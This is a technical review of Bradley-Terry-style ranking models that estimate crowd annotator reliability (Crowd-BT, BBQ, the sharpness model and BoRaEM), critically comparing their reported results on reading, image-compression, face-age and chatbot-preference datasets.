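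At the best setting, λ = 1, the pooled fit correctly ordered 68.15% of pairs with different reading levels, and Crowd-BT correctly ordered 69.78%. Crowd-BT was also ahead at the other four values of λ, by 0.6 to 1.7 points. A model that gave each annotator their own noise level instead of a reversal rate scored 68.62%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting did worst, reaching at most 67.00%. The vote discards the annotators' identities and the margin, so a pair decided by three votes to two counts the same as a unanimous one.

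An improvement of 1.6 points means that about one more pair in 60 is in the right order. The fair comparison is with the simulated crowd whose average η was 0.909, where the gain was 1.7 points. Crowd-BT helps a great deal when many annotators are bad, as in the jump from 0.542 to 0.849, but the reading crowd seems to have been a good one.

Some independent evidence supports this. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, checked about 8,000 of the reading votes for annotators who favored the left or right side of the screen regardless of the texts, and flagged only 6 of 346. Their check would not catch someone who clicks at random. Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016), in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, used a version of the data that includes CrowdFlower's long-run ratings of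 the annotators, which averaged above 0.75.

Annotators probably shared most of the errors that kept accuracy below 70%. If random votes were the main cause, collecting more votes should have kept raising accuracy. But when Chen and colleagues added the votes in random order, accuracy reached about 67.1% after 7,250 votes, and the remaining 5,500 or so raised it only to about 68.4%. The annotators saw a passage rather than the whole text, and what adults find challenging need not match the grade that an expert assigned. Crowd-BT cannot correct shared errors because it estimates annotators' reliability from how well their votes fit the common ranking.

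Chen and colleagues report that about half of the annotators were estimated to be perfect. The other half could also be reliable, because with only 20 votes each, chance matters a lot, and the fit cannot set η above 1. Even a crowd of perfect annotators would produce a similar split. About half would do slightly better than the model expects and have their estimates capped at 1, while the rest would do slightly worse and get lower estimates.

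Crowd-BT's gain was again small when language models replaced human annotators. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) had eight models compare summaries of news articles and measured how well the resulting rankings correlated with human scores. The correlation was 0.473 for a pooled fit and 0.484 for Crowd-BT, even though one of the eight models chose almost at random. A pooled fit reached 0.494 when it used the models' probabilities for each answer instead of only their choices. Crowd-BT cannot use these probabilities. Researchers still compare new methods with Crowd-BT. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) do so in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, partly on the reading texts.

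### Choosing the next pair and the next annotator

Chen and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing which vote to buy next, instead of taking the votes as given. The rule selects a pair of texts and an annotator together, because the value of a comparison depends on who makes it. Karger and colleagues' worst-case result against adaptive schemes does not apply here, because the organizer can return to annotators who have done well.

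The rule needs to keep track of how uncertain each estimate is. It describes each score by a normal distribution and each η by a beta distribution, which works like a tally of α faithful reports and β reversed ones. After annotator k votes for i over j, the estimate of s_i changes by

variance of s_i × (probability that i won the underlying comparison, given the vote − the same probability before the vote)

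and the estimate of s_j moves in the opposite direction, in proportion to its own variance. Suppose the two items have equal estimates and a variance of 1. If the annotator's tally is 10 to 1, the probability that i won rises from 0.5 to 0.91, so the estimate of s_i rises by 0.41. With an even tally, the vote changes nothing. With a tally of 1 to 10, the estimate falls by 0.41. The formulas are approximate, but they take the same short time however many votes have come before.

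To choose the next question, the rule works out how far each possible answer would shift these distributions. It measures a shift by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and computes

expected gain = average over the two possible answers of (shift in s_i + shift in s_j + γ × shift in η_k)

The rule weights the gain from each possible answer by that answer's probability, then selects the question with the highest expected gain. With 491 texts and 624 annotators, there are 75 million combinations of text pair and annotator to consider each time, though computers can evaluate them in parallel.

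The exploration weight γ sets how much the rule favors learning about annotators over learning the ranking. These goals conflict because a pair whose order is already clear is a good test of an annotator but adds little to the ranking, while an uncertain pair adds more to the ranking but is a poor test. In a simulation with an average η of 0.667, accuracy with γ = 0 rose quickly at first but later declined, because too many questions went to bad annotators. With γ = 30, the first few hundred votes went mostly to testing annotators, and accuracy rose slowly. Chen and colleagues recommend a γ of about 5 for a small budget and 10 for a large one, or starting high and halving γ after each quarter of the budget. When nearly all annotators are good, γ = 0 works as well as any other value because there is little to learn about them.

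On the reading data, they counted how many votes each strategy needed to reach a given share of the best accuracy, which for this faster version of the method was 68.43%:

| Share of the best accuracy | γ = 0 | γ = 5 | γ = 20 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 450 | 850 | 2,150 |
| 95% | 700 | 850 | 2,450 | 5,350 |
| 98% | 1,850 | 1,400 | 3,650 | 7,250 |

This is the basis for the paper's claim that the rule achieves 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the labeling cost, since 400 is about 3% of 12,728. The claim is correct but makes the result look stronger than it is. Ninety percent of 68.43% is 61.6%, and a random order would already get 50%, so those 400 votes cover a little under two-thirds of the distance from chance to the best result. The 400 also comes from γ = 0, the setting without exploration, which is further evidence that the crowd was good. Random choice needs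 only 17% of the votes to reach the same accuracy. The ratio between the columns is more useful. With γ = 5, the rule needs between a fifth and a sixth of the votes that random choice does at all three levels.

Three years later, Chen, Jiao and Lin criticized the rule as a heuristic without a clear objective. A large shift in the estimates need not improve the ranking, for example when it only moves the top item further ahead. Their own rule picks the pair and annotator with the largest expected increase in Kendall's tau. In a simulation with 100 items and 50 annotators, both their rule and random choice did better than the Crowd-BT rule. However, they ran the Crowd-BT rule with γ = 1, and Chen and colleagues had written in 2013 that values from 5 to 10 could do much better. On 7,898 of the reading votes, the Crowd-BT rule did worse than the new one at small budgets but matched it at larger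 ones. In that test, the new rule could pick only from votes already cast, so it could not assign new pairs to reliable annotators.

Athalye's *Implementing a Scalable Judging System* describes how the programming contest HackMIT used the rule to find the ten best of 195 projects. The annotators were the contest's 108 judges, who walked around an exhibition with their phones, compared each project with the one they had seen before, and cast 1,351 votes in total. The software sent each judge to the project with the highest expected gain. This search was much smaller than in the reading test, because the annotator and one of the two items were already fixed. A panel of five then picked the winners from the top ten without the algorithm. Athalye was happy with how it went, but nobody can say how accurate the ranking was, because a contest has no answer key.

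## BBQ: votes that are either informed or random

When an annotator votes against a clear favorite, Crowd-BT allows that they may have reported the opposite of their judgment. A simpler explanation is that they weren't paying attention and clicked at random. Aczel and colleagues based BBQ (short for a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model with annotator quality) on that explanation and presented the model at ICML in 2026. BBQ applies the spammer-versus-expert assumption to individual votes rather than to annotators.

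### The same errors under another name

Annotator k follows Bradley-Terry with probability q_k and otherwise flips a fair coin, which gives the coin-flip mixture:

P(k votes for i over j) = q_k σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − q_k) × ½

Early work on training AI from human feedback used a similar mixture but assumed that everyone answers at random 10% of the time. BBQ instead estimates a separate q for each annotator.

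The coin-flip mixture turns out to be the reversal mixture in disguise. Half of all coin flips happen to match the judgment the annotator would have made by looking properly. Someone who flips a coin on 20% of comparisons therefore reports the opposite of that judgment on only 10% of them. In general, the vote matches the judgment with probability q + (1 − q)/2, which is what Crowd-BT calls η. Solving for q gives

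q_k = 2η_k − 1

With this substitution, the two formulas agree for every pair of items. For example, if an informed annotator would choose an item 90% of the time, the reversal mixture with η = 0.9 gives it a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the coin-flip mixture with q = 0.8 gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Even with unlimited votes, one could not tell whether an annotator guesses on a fifth of the comparisons or reverses a tenth of them.

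The equivalence fails below η = 0.5, because q would have to be negative, which BBQ doesn't allow. Apart from this difference in allowed range, any difference between the two methods' results must come from the priors (the assumptions about scores and annotators before any votes arrive), the fitting method or the software.

The "Crowd-BT" that the experiments compare with BBQ is a Google Research program, which Aczel and colleagues describe as a simplified version of the 2013 method. The results may therefore not carry over to Crowd-BT as Chen and colleagues published it. Google's researchers use the program to rank compressed images. In *Multi-bitrate JPEG compression perceptual evaluation dataset 2023*, Versari, Szabadka and colleagues (2023) refer readers to it for scores that take annotator reliability into account, and their full calculation also uses answers to gold questions.

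### How the fit works

BBQ uses EM, and the hidden fact about each vote is whether it was informed. Each round starts by computing the probability w that it was, given the current estimates. If d is the winner's score minus the loser's, then

w = q σ(d) / (q σ(d) + (1 − q)/2)

Suppose an annotator's votes are informed with probability q = 0.8, and the annotator votes for an item that should win 90% of informed comparisons. The probability of an informed vote for that item is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the probability of a random vote for it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The probability w that the vote was informed is therefore 0.72/0.82, or about 0.88. If the annotator votes for the other item, the two probabilities are 0.08 and 0.1, and w is about 0.44. The vote against the favorite counts about half as much as the vote for it, even though the same annotator cast both.

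The second step uses these values of w to update the annotators' qualities:

new q_k = (sum of w over k's votes + 9) / (number of k's votes + 10)

The 9 and the 10 come from the prior on q, a Beta(10, 2) distribution. The prior has the same effect as ten imaginary votes, nine of them informed, so each person's q starts at 0.9.

The items' strengths, which are the exponentials of their scores, get a similar update:

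new u_i = (sum of w over the votes i won + 4) / (sum of w / (u_i + u_j) over all of i's votes + 0.1)

This is Zermelo's method from the 1920s with two changes. Each vote is weighted by the probability that it was informed, and a Gamma prior with shape 5 and rate 0.1 adds the 4 and the 0.1. The prior keeps the scores finite, as the imaginary item does in Crowd-BT, but it acts more strongly at the top of the ranking. Its pull on an item's score is 4 − 0.1u, where u is the item's strength. The pull is 3.6 upward at a strength of 4 and 36 downward at a strength of 400, while the pull of a single vote never exceeds 1.

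As always with EM, no round can make the fit worse. Aczel and colleagues present this guarantee as an advantage over gradient-based methods, which adjust the estimates in small steps whose size someone has to choose. But Chen and colleagues' alternating procedure has the same guarantee, and either method can stop at a local maximum that is not the best fit. In practice, Google's program failed to converge when there were only one or two annotators. It also took about 15 minutes to fit the largest dataset once, while BBQ took a few seconds. The difference in speed matters when one repeats the fit thousands of times to see how stable a ranking is.

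### How quickly a spammer loses influence

BBQ's prior gives newcomers a lot of credit, and it takes many votes to lose it. Suppose the scores are already known and every comparison has a favorite that should win 90% of the time. An informed annotator who chooses the favorite in 18 of 20 votes ends up with a q of 0.92. A spammer who flips a coin and chooses it in exactly half gets the following estimates:

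| Votes cast by the spammer | Estimated q |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.64 |
| 36 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 0.18 |

In the main experiment, annotators cast an average of 36 votes each. After that many votes, the model still treats about half of the spammer's votes as informed. That share would fall more slowly on real data, where many pairs are close and a wrong answer is weak evidence that the annotator voted at random.

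With these settings, BBQ never removes an annotator completely, although the paper's abstract mentions "downweighting or removing" unreliable ones. The update formula keeps q at or above 9/(n + 10) after n votes, which is 0.20 for 36 votes. However, the spammer's most damaging votes lose most of their weight. At q = 0.53, a vote against a 90% favorite counts as 0.18 of a vote, while a vote for it counts as 0.67.

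Aczel and colleagues varied the number of annotators and the number of votes per annotator. When either was small, BBQ and Google's program performed about equally well, and a pooled fit could do better than Google's program. BBQ's lead over the pooled fit grew as either number increased. Aczel and colleagues give no minimum, but BBQ's clearest gains came on datasets averaging 33 to 38 votes per annotator. A few dozen votes per annotator can be enough if the annotators differ in quality.

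### Screening compared with modeling

The main experiment shows how much such a model adds when one could simply choose better annotators. On the platform of the company Mabyduck, 112 annotators saw an original image next to two compressed versions and chose the version that looked more similar to the original, with no option to declare a tie. The versions came from 28 image-compression models, and the software chose the pairs at random. Fifty of the annotators had passed tests of color vision and of their ability to see faint shapes, and had practiced on training comparisons. The other 62 had not gone through this screening. The two groups cast about the same number of votes, 2,012 and 2,062.

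One of the paper's three authors, Lucas Theis, worked for Mabyduck, which sells such rankings. The company benefits if customers trust its annotators and statistics, so an independent replication would be useful.

This task has no answer key, so Aczel and colleagues measured stability instead. They resampled the annotators with replacement 10,000 times and refitted the models each time. Top-1 agreement is the share of these repetitions in which the top-ranked item was the same as in the complete data. The pooled fit uses the same prior on the scores as BBQ.

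| Annotators | Pooled fit | Google's Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 112 | 75.1% | 85.3% | 99.3% |
| 50 screened | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| 62 unscreened | 24.3% | 33.2% | 61.9% |

A pooled fit on the screened annotators alone is about as stable as BBQ on everyone, and it uses half the votes. Adding the unscreened annotators lowers the pooled fit's stability from 99% to 75%, but lowers BBQ's by only half a percentage point. BBQ can therefore keep results stable when careless annotators join a good crowd. It is less effective when nobody in the crowd has been screened, and the winner still differs in nearly four repetitions out of ten. The experiment doesn't show whether the screened annotators did better because of the tests or the practice.

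A stable ranking can still be wrong, because a method that always named the same wrong winner would score 100% for stability. The experiment includes one test of correctness, since the original image was among the items and should rank first for similarity to itself. Using the unscreened votes, BBQ ranked it first, but the pooled fit and Google's program did not.

The hidden original probably also helped BBQ identify careless annotators. About one random pair in 14 includes it, so a typical annotator would have seen it two or three times. A vote against such a clear winner was probably random, so these comparisons work much like gold questions, although they aren't labeled as such in the model's input. A dataset without such an obvious winner would provide fewer clues about which annotators are careless.

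The rest of the ranking hardly depends on the method. With all 112 annotators, the average Kendall's tau between the repetitions and the complete data was 0.924 for the pooled fit, 0.925 for Google's program and 0.927 for BBQ. The 28 items form 378 pairs, so BBQ's lead over the pooled fit amounts to about half a pair. Swapping the first and second items changes tau by only 0.005, which is why the methods can differ much more on the winner than on the overall order. Adding the unscreened annotators to the screened ones made the overall order more stable, raising the pooled fit's tau from 0.912 to 0.924.

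A study can use both screening and a model. *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (2026) describes a study in which Mabyduck tested annotators for color blindness, contrast sensitivity and a basic ability to notice compression errors before their votes went into a Bayesian ranking.

Two other image datasets help show when modeling annotator quality improves results. *Conditional Hallucinations for Image Compression* (2024), by two of BBQ's authors, collected 1,531 votes from 40 people, who cast at most 50 each and took a median of 7.8 seconds per vote. Top-1 agreement was 57% for the pooled fit, 67% for Google's program and 77% for BBQ. *Good, Cheap, and Fast* (2024) collected more than 3,000 votes from each of five people, and all three methods scored above 99%. Aczel and colleagues suspect that these five were the paper's own authors. With so many votes, BBQ could estimate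 each person's quality precisely, but there was little carelessness to correct. The five still agreed on individual answers only around 80% of the time.

### Rankings of language models

Aczel and colleagues also tested BBQ on two sets of votes about chatbots. MT-Bench has 3,355 votes from 65 annotators on six language models, and all three methods ranked the same model first in every repetition. The paper describes the annotators as crowd workers, but LMSYS (2023), the research group that published the votes, reports that they were mostly graduate students with expertise in the questions' subjects. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. With expert annotators and a clear favorite, this dataset is a weak test of how well the methods handle spam.

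The other dataset, HUMAINE, comes from Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research. Participants talked with two anonymous models and then said which was better. Top-1 agreement was 97.3% for the pooled fit, 97.5% for BBQ and 85.6% for Google's program. BBQ uses the same noise model as Google's program, so the program's lower agreement must come from its settings or fitting method. These may also explain part of BBQ's lead on the image data.

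BBQ had little to improve in any case. *HUMAINE*, Prolific's own account of the project, describes automatic checks for participants who made little effort. Its analysis, which used a more elaborate version of Bradley-Terry, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a 97% chance of being the best of 27 models.

The number of votes per annotator in HUMAINE is also uncertain. Aczel and colleagues count 105,220 votes from 1,977 annotators, or 53 each. Prolific reports 21,352 completed comparisons with five questions each, which gives nearly the same total, so each answer seems to have counted as a separate vote. But one person's five answers about the same two conversations are not independent, because someone who was distracted may give five bad answers, and someone who liked one chatbot's tone may prefer it on every question.

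Prolific also counts far more people. It reports over 20,000 participants with two conversations each, and *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a paper on the same project, gives 23,404. If these were all different people, each would have cast about five votes on a single pair. BBQ's ten imaginary votes would then outweigh the real ones two to one, and the quality estimates would mean very little. The counts are consistent only if people came back about ten times on average and Prolific counted every visit.

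### Checking the quality estimates

Aczel and colleagues tested whether q measures reliability by comparing each annotator's q with the share of their votes that agreed with the final ranking. The correlation was 0.55 among screened annotators and 0.72 among unscreened annotators. This check is partly circular, because BBQ gives people a high q when their votes fit the ranking. If most of a crowd preferred sharp images to faithful ones, the correlation would be just as high.

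The screening tests are better evidence because they don't depend on the votes. Several unscreened annotators had low agreement and a low q, as one would expect if q reflects real differences in care or eyesight. Gold questions that were not used to fit the model would be a stronger test.

Some unscreened annotators agreed with the ranking less than half the time. Aczel and colleagues interpret this as systematic disagreement, but it could also be chance. Unscreened annotators cast 33 votes on average, and with that many votes, about one in seven annotators who voted at random would agree with the ranking less than 40% of the time.

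If some annotators voted against the true order, perhaps because they misread the question, BBQ could only reduce their influence. Crowd-BT can give such a person an η near 0 and use their votes in reverse. In BBQ, someone who chose the weaker item in all 36 votes, each time against a 90% favorite, would get a q of 0.24, and their votes would still pull the ranking slightly in the wrong direction. But a model that can reverse votes may also reverse those of a spammer whose random choices happened to go mostly against the true order. When each person casts only a few dozen votes and few people are adversarial, reducing the influence of suspect votes is probably safer than reversing them.

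Aczel and colleagues also tested BBQ's error bars by simulating two equally good items and counting how often the 99% intervals wrongly showed a difference. This happened slightly less than 1% of the time with BBQ and Google's program, as it should, and about 0.1% of the time with the pooled fit. But when two items are equally good, informed votes are random too, so all the simulated annotators behave alike. The simulation therefore doesn't show how accurate the error bars are when careful and careless people compare items that really differ.

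Finally, BBQ does not use the order of the votes, so shuffling them would leave its estimates unchanged. Someone who always clicks on the left image does no special harm if the software places the images at random, because their votes then look like coin flips. Changes over a session are harder to handle. If an annotator pays attention for 20 comparisons and then guesses on the next 20, BBQ estimates one q for all 40, somewhere above one half. At a q of 0.5, a vote for a 90% favorite counts for only 0.64, whether it was an informed early vote or a late guess that happened to match the favorite. A run of bad votes near the end would be a strong hint that the person had stopped looking, but BBQ does not take it into account.

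## Annotators who differ by degree: the sharpness model

Crowd-BT and BBQ both describe an unreliable annotator as someone who can judge the items as well as anybody else but whose votes sometimes go astray. Other annotators pay attention throughout and simply cannot see small differences. To describe them, Jin and colleagues multiply the score gap by a number for each annotator, the sharpness β_k:

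P(k votes for i over j) = σ(β_k (s_i − s_j))

At β = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At β = 0 every vote is a coin flip, so a spammer is one point on a continuous scale instead of a separate kind of annotator. As β grows, the annotator approaches a hammer, who is never wrong. Negative values describe adversarial annotators.

The formula follows from assuming that an annotator compares two scores that each include random error. Sharpness divides that error, so the error is twice as large for an annotator with a sharpness of 0.5 as for one with a sharpness of 1. An adversarial annotator sees each item's score subtracted from a constant, which reverses the ranking and has the same effect as changing the sign of β.

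### Careless or unskilled?

An annotator who flips a coin on half of all comparisons (q = 0.5) is hard to tell from an attentive one with a sharpness of 0.5, as long as the pairs are close:

| Score gap | Votes for the better item, coin-flip mixture with q = 0.5 | Votes for the better item, sharpness 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 56% |
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 69% | 73% |
| 4 | 74% | 88% |
| 8 | 75% | 98% |

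The careless annotator guesses half the time even when the answer is obvious, so their accuracy never exceeds 75%. The unskilled one makes mistakes mainly on close pairs, so only accuracy on easy pairs can distinguish the two.

Even then, telling the two explanations apart takes a fair number of votes. Suppose we know the scores, we start out considering both explanations equally likely, and the annotator has a sharpness of 0.5. On pairs with a gap of 4, about 50 votes make that explanation 20 times as likely as the other. On pairs with a gap of 1, it takes about 30,000. Annotators in the reading test cast about 20 votes each, which would rarely be enough to classify one person, though the votes of a whole crowd might show which model fits better.

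The choice of model matters most for votes against a clear favorite. In the sharpness model, a vote pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down with a force of β(1 − σ(βd)), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. If someone with a sharpness of 0.5 votes against an item that leads by 4, the force is 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.5. In the coin-flip mixture with q = 0.5, the same vote has a force of only 0.03, because the model treats it as a probable random click.

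The sharpness model therefore fits occasional lapses poorly. Suppose an annotator has a sharpness of 1 but flips a coin on a tenth of comparisons. The best-fitting sharpness is 0.89 if all their pairs have a gap of 1, 0.66 if the gap is 4, and 0.37 if it is 8. The estimate falls as the pairs get easier because the model can only account for mistakes on easy pairs by lowering the sharpness. The coin-flip mixture has the opposite problem with an attentive annotator whose sharpness is 0.5. It would estimate that 53% of their votes are informed at a gap of 1 and 79% at a gap of 4.

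A model could include both a sharpness and a rate of random votes for each annotator, but the two would be hard to tell apart with only a few dozen votes per person.

### Why only relative sharpness counts

Doubling every score and halving every β leaves each product β_k(s_i − s_j), and therefore each probability, unchanged. So if a crowd disagrees a lot about a set of photographs, one cannot tell from the votes whether the annotators are unskilled or the photographs are nearly equal in quality. With a single annotator, as Qian and colleagues point out, the sharpness cannot be separated from the scores. With several annotators, the ratios between their sharpness values are still meaningful, so one annotator can be found to be twice as sharp as another on the same items. But a sharpness of 0.8 in one dataset cannot be compared with 0.8 in another.

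Crowd-BT and BBQ avoid this ambiguity by giving every informed judgment a sharpness of 1, which fixes the scale of the scores. As a result, they cannot represent some annotators as sharper than others.

People who fit the sharpness model set the scale by convention. Xie and colleagues suggest making the average sharpness 1, while Shejole and colleagues rescale the scores so that their root-mean-square is 1. Neither convention affects the ranking. But multiplying every sharpness and every score by −1 reverses the ranking without changing any probability, which is the mirror problem again. Jin and colleagues address this by starting every annotator at a sharpness of 1, and they acknowledge that this assumes most annotators are trustworthy.

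### Fitting by small steps or by formula

The log-likelihood is concave in either the scores or the sharpnesses when the other is held fixed. When both vary, it can have several peaks, as in Crowd-BT. Jin and colleagues alternate between small uphill steps in the scores and in the sharpnesses. They average each annotator's votes before averaging across annotators, so someone who cast five votes has the same total weight as someone who cast 500.

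Shejole and colleagues fit the same model with an EM algorithm called BoRaEM, after "Boltzmann-rational", another name for the sharpness model. The hidden fact in BBQ's version of EM is whether a vote was informed. BoRaEM instead attaches to each vote a hidden number, called a Pólya-Gamma variable, that has no meaning outside the mathematics. Its purpose is to replace the log-likelihood of each vote with a parabola, whose peak one can find by formula. If x is the product of the annotator's sharpness and the winner's lead d, the parabola is

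x/2 − κx²/2, with κ = tanh(x₀/2) / (2x₀)

where x₀ is the value of x at the current estimates. κ is 0.25 when x₀ is 0 and falls to 0.12 when x₀ is 4 or −4. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute κ for every vote.
2. Holding the scores fixed, set each annotator's sharpness to (½ × sum of d) / (sum of κd² + 1), where both sums run over that annotator's votes.
3. Holding the sharpnesses fixed, solve a system of linear equations for the scores.
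4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 a few times, shift and rescale the scores to their conventional average and spread, and adjust the sharpnesses to match.

Suppose an annotator has cast ten votes, all on pairs with a gap of 2. If five went to the better item, the leads cancel and the sharpness becomes 0 in one update. If nine did, the sum of d is 16, and the sharpness settles at 0.89 if the scores stay the same.

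Without the 1 in the denominator, it would settle at 1.10. The 1 comes from a prior that pulls every sharpness toward zero, so BoRaEM gives little influence to people who have cast few votes. BBQ instead starts by assuming that 90% of a newcomer's votes are informed.

### What the theorems guarantee

BoRaEM is a form of EM, so the fit never gets worse from one round to the next, but the algorithm may not reach the best possible fit.

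Steps 2 and 3 could in principle get stuck at a poor solution of a single round's parabola problem. The main theorem of Shejole and colleagues shows that, under certain conditions, every local solution for that round is within a bounded distance of the best one. The bound is zero only if one sharpness per annotator and one score per item can reproduce that round's targets exactly.

The proof's conditions are far from those in practice. It assumes all scores are within 0.1 of zero, so even the best item would beat the worst in only 55% of an expert's votes. The number of votes must also be at least proportional to the number of annotators times the number of items. For the paper's largest dataset, that product is 37 million, about 150 times the number of votes.

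The proof also assumes that no annotator's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. An annotator must then compare fewer pairs than there are items, but the constants in the proof require far more votes than that from each annotator. The conditions are therefore hard to satisfy together, even in theory. The theorem does not explain the good results below, though they are evidence that the algorithm works.

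Jin and colleagues prove that if their own method starts close enough to the true scores and sharpnesses, its error shrinks by a constant factor in every round, down to a floor that depends on the number of votes. They leave open how to guarantee such a starting point. Neither theorem rules out an upside-down ranking.

Xie and colleagues prove that if the sharpness model is true and annotators differ in sharpness, estimating sharpness gives score estimates that vary less from sample to sample than those of a pooled fit. This result is for very large samples and does not hold in general when each annotator has cast only a few votes.

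### Simulated crowds and a test with countries

Jin and colleagues simulated votes from the sharpness model itself, with 20 items and nine annotators, three of them sharper than the other six. In one setting, the three had a sharpness of 10, the six had 0.25, and each annotator cast about 150 votes. Kendall's tau was 0.812 for the pooled fit, 0.933 for Crowd-BT and 0.934 for the sharpness model. Crowd-BT did almost as well as the sharpness model despite assuming the wrong kind of error, because the six weaker annotators were practically spammers, which both models can describe. All true scores lay between 0 and 1, so these six never had more than a 56% chance of ranking a pair correctly.

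The extra parameters can also make the fit slightly less accurate. When all nine annotators had the same sharpness of 2.5 and cast about 76 votes each, Jin and colleagues found a tau of 0.820 for the pooled fit, 0.807 for the sharpness model and 0.803 for Crowd-BT. Shejole and colleagues also found that pooled fits were more accurate than models with an annotator term in simulations without adversarial annotators, when 500 annotators cast only a few thousand votes in total, or a handful each.

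The annotator term improves the ranking far more when some annotators are adversarial. In one of Jin and colleagues' settings, where a third of the annotators had negative sharpness, tau was 0.323 for the pooled fit, 0.742 for Crowd-BT and 0.766 for the sharpness model. Crowd-BT's results also varied nearly three times as much between the 100 trials, which a single trial with a reversed ranking would be enough to explain.

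Shejole and colleagues also drew sharpness uniformly from −1 to 1 and report that models with an annotator term still did well. This is surprising because such a crowd has about as many adversarial annotators as good ones, so about half the rankings should come out reversed. They report that BoRaEM performs identically whether every annotator's sharpness starts at a given value or at its negative, although flipping the sign should reverse the ranking. Both results would make sense if the evaluation corrected the direction of the ranking before scoring it.

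Jin and colleagues also tested the models with real people, asking 199 Mechanical Turk annotators which of two countries has more inhabitants. Each annotator answered 16 questions about pairs from a set of 15 countries. Of the 105 possible pairs, the pooled fit put 13 in the wrong order, Crowd-BT 12 and the sharpness model 11. These are each method's best results across four settings of the weight on the imaginary item, and picking the best setting requires knowing the correct answers. The one-pair difference between Crowd-BT and the sharpness model is too small to favor either.

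### Face ages: a benchmark that gold questions had already cleaned

Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2021) ran a much larger test in *IMDB-WIKI-SbS*. They took 9,150 photographs of faces from IMDb and Wikipedia, with 75 for each sex at every age from 10 to 70. On the crowdsourcing platform Toloka, 4,091 annotators picked the older of two people in 250,249 pairs, about 61 pairs each. Only one annotator judged each pair, so a majority vote was impossible, but each photograph appeared in about 55 comparisons.

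Shejole and colleagues compared several methods on these votes and on the reading data. Accuracy is again the share of pairs in the right order:

| Method | Accuracy, face ages | Accuracy, reading | Running time, face ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 seconds |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 seconds |
| Sharpness model, Jin and colleagues' method | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 seconds |
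| Sharpness model, BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 seconds |

On the face-age data, BoRaEM's accuracy is 0.2 percentage points higher than the pooled fit's, a difference of one pair in 500. Its lead over the other two annotator models is even smaller, and the paper gives error ranges for the running times but not for the accuracies. BoRaEM's clearest advantage here is speed. It fits the same model about 13 times as fast as Jin and colleagues' method, with practically the same result.

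The small gain is unsurprising, because Pavlichenko and Ustalov had screened the crowd. Only the top half of Toloka's annotators could take part. Each page had three ordinary comparisons and one gold question, in which the two people were more than 20 years apart in age. Annotators who failed the gold questions lost access to the task. If one failure was enough to remove an annotator, someone who clicked at random would have lasted two pages on average and cast six ordinary votes. Someone who flipped a coin on a tenth of comparisons would have had a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 pages, the average number per person.

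An attentive annotator who could not tell a 40-year-old from a 45-year-old would have passed the easy gold questions every time. Such questions remove careless people but keep unskilled ones, so the remaining annotators differed mostly in the way the sharpness model assumes. The benchmark therefore gives that model an advantage over the mixtures, but the advantage was only a few hundredths of a point.

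Most of the remaining errors must have other causes. Some people look older or younger than they are, and every annotator sees the same face. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), many of the ages recorded in the answer key are also wrong, so that study reconstructed them from dates of birth and the years the pictures were taken.

### Three analyses of the reading data

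On the reading data, Crowd-BT beats BoRaEM by 0.43 points. One might take this as a sign that the reading crowd contained more careless people than the face-age crowd, which would fit the lack of a similar screening. But two other comparisons on the reading texts put the models in the opposite order. The figures are values of Kendall's tau:

| Analysis | Pooled fit | Crowd-BT | Sharpness model |
|---|---|---|---|
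| Jin and colleagues | 0.347 | 0.374 | 0.376 |
| Xie and colleagues | 0.340 | 0.354 | 0.375 |
| Shejole and colleagues | 0.341 | 0.378 | 0.370 |

Crowd-BT's result differs by 0.024 between analyses, which is more than the difference between the two models within any one analysis. The software, the settings and the choice of data probably account for this. Shejole and colleagues, for example, used 472 texts and 11,763 votes, while Jin and colleagues used 490 texts and 12,728 votes. An annotator term helps a little in all three analyses, but the results are no reason to prefer one kind over the other.

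Some researchers now apply the sharpness model to language models that compare texts. Qian and colleagues found that their sharpness estimates correlated strongly with how rarely a model's preferences formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Counting these cycles uses the same comparisons but not the fitted ranking, so it is a more independent check than comparing an annotator's votes with the final order.

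A single number per annotator doesn't capture any variation in a language model's reliability across tasks, or any biases that similar models share. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) lists both as gaps in its own version of the model.

### Adding spammers on purpose

Since the face-age data contained few spammers, Shejole and colleagues added artificial ones. They tested four kinds of crowd, adding annotators who choose at random, annotators who always favor the same side of the screen, adversarial annotators who report the opposite of the right answer, or equal shares of all three. Each artificial annotator cast about as many votes as a real one. They added at most 0.8 spammers for every original annotator, which made the added spammers 44.4% of all annotators.

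As the share of spammers rose, the sharpness models stayed the most accurate, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, a model that accounts for position bias. The pooled fit became much less accurate. Results on the reading data were broadly similar.

Reversed votes harm a pooled fit more than random votes do. If 44.4% of votes are random, the better item's expected margin over 50% shrinks to 56% of its original size. If the same share of votes are reversals of an informed judgment, the margin shrinks to 11%, and establishing the order of a pair with the same confidence takes about 80 times as many votes as it would without the reversals. The equal mixture shrinks the margin to 41%.

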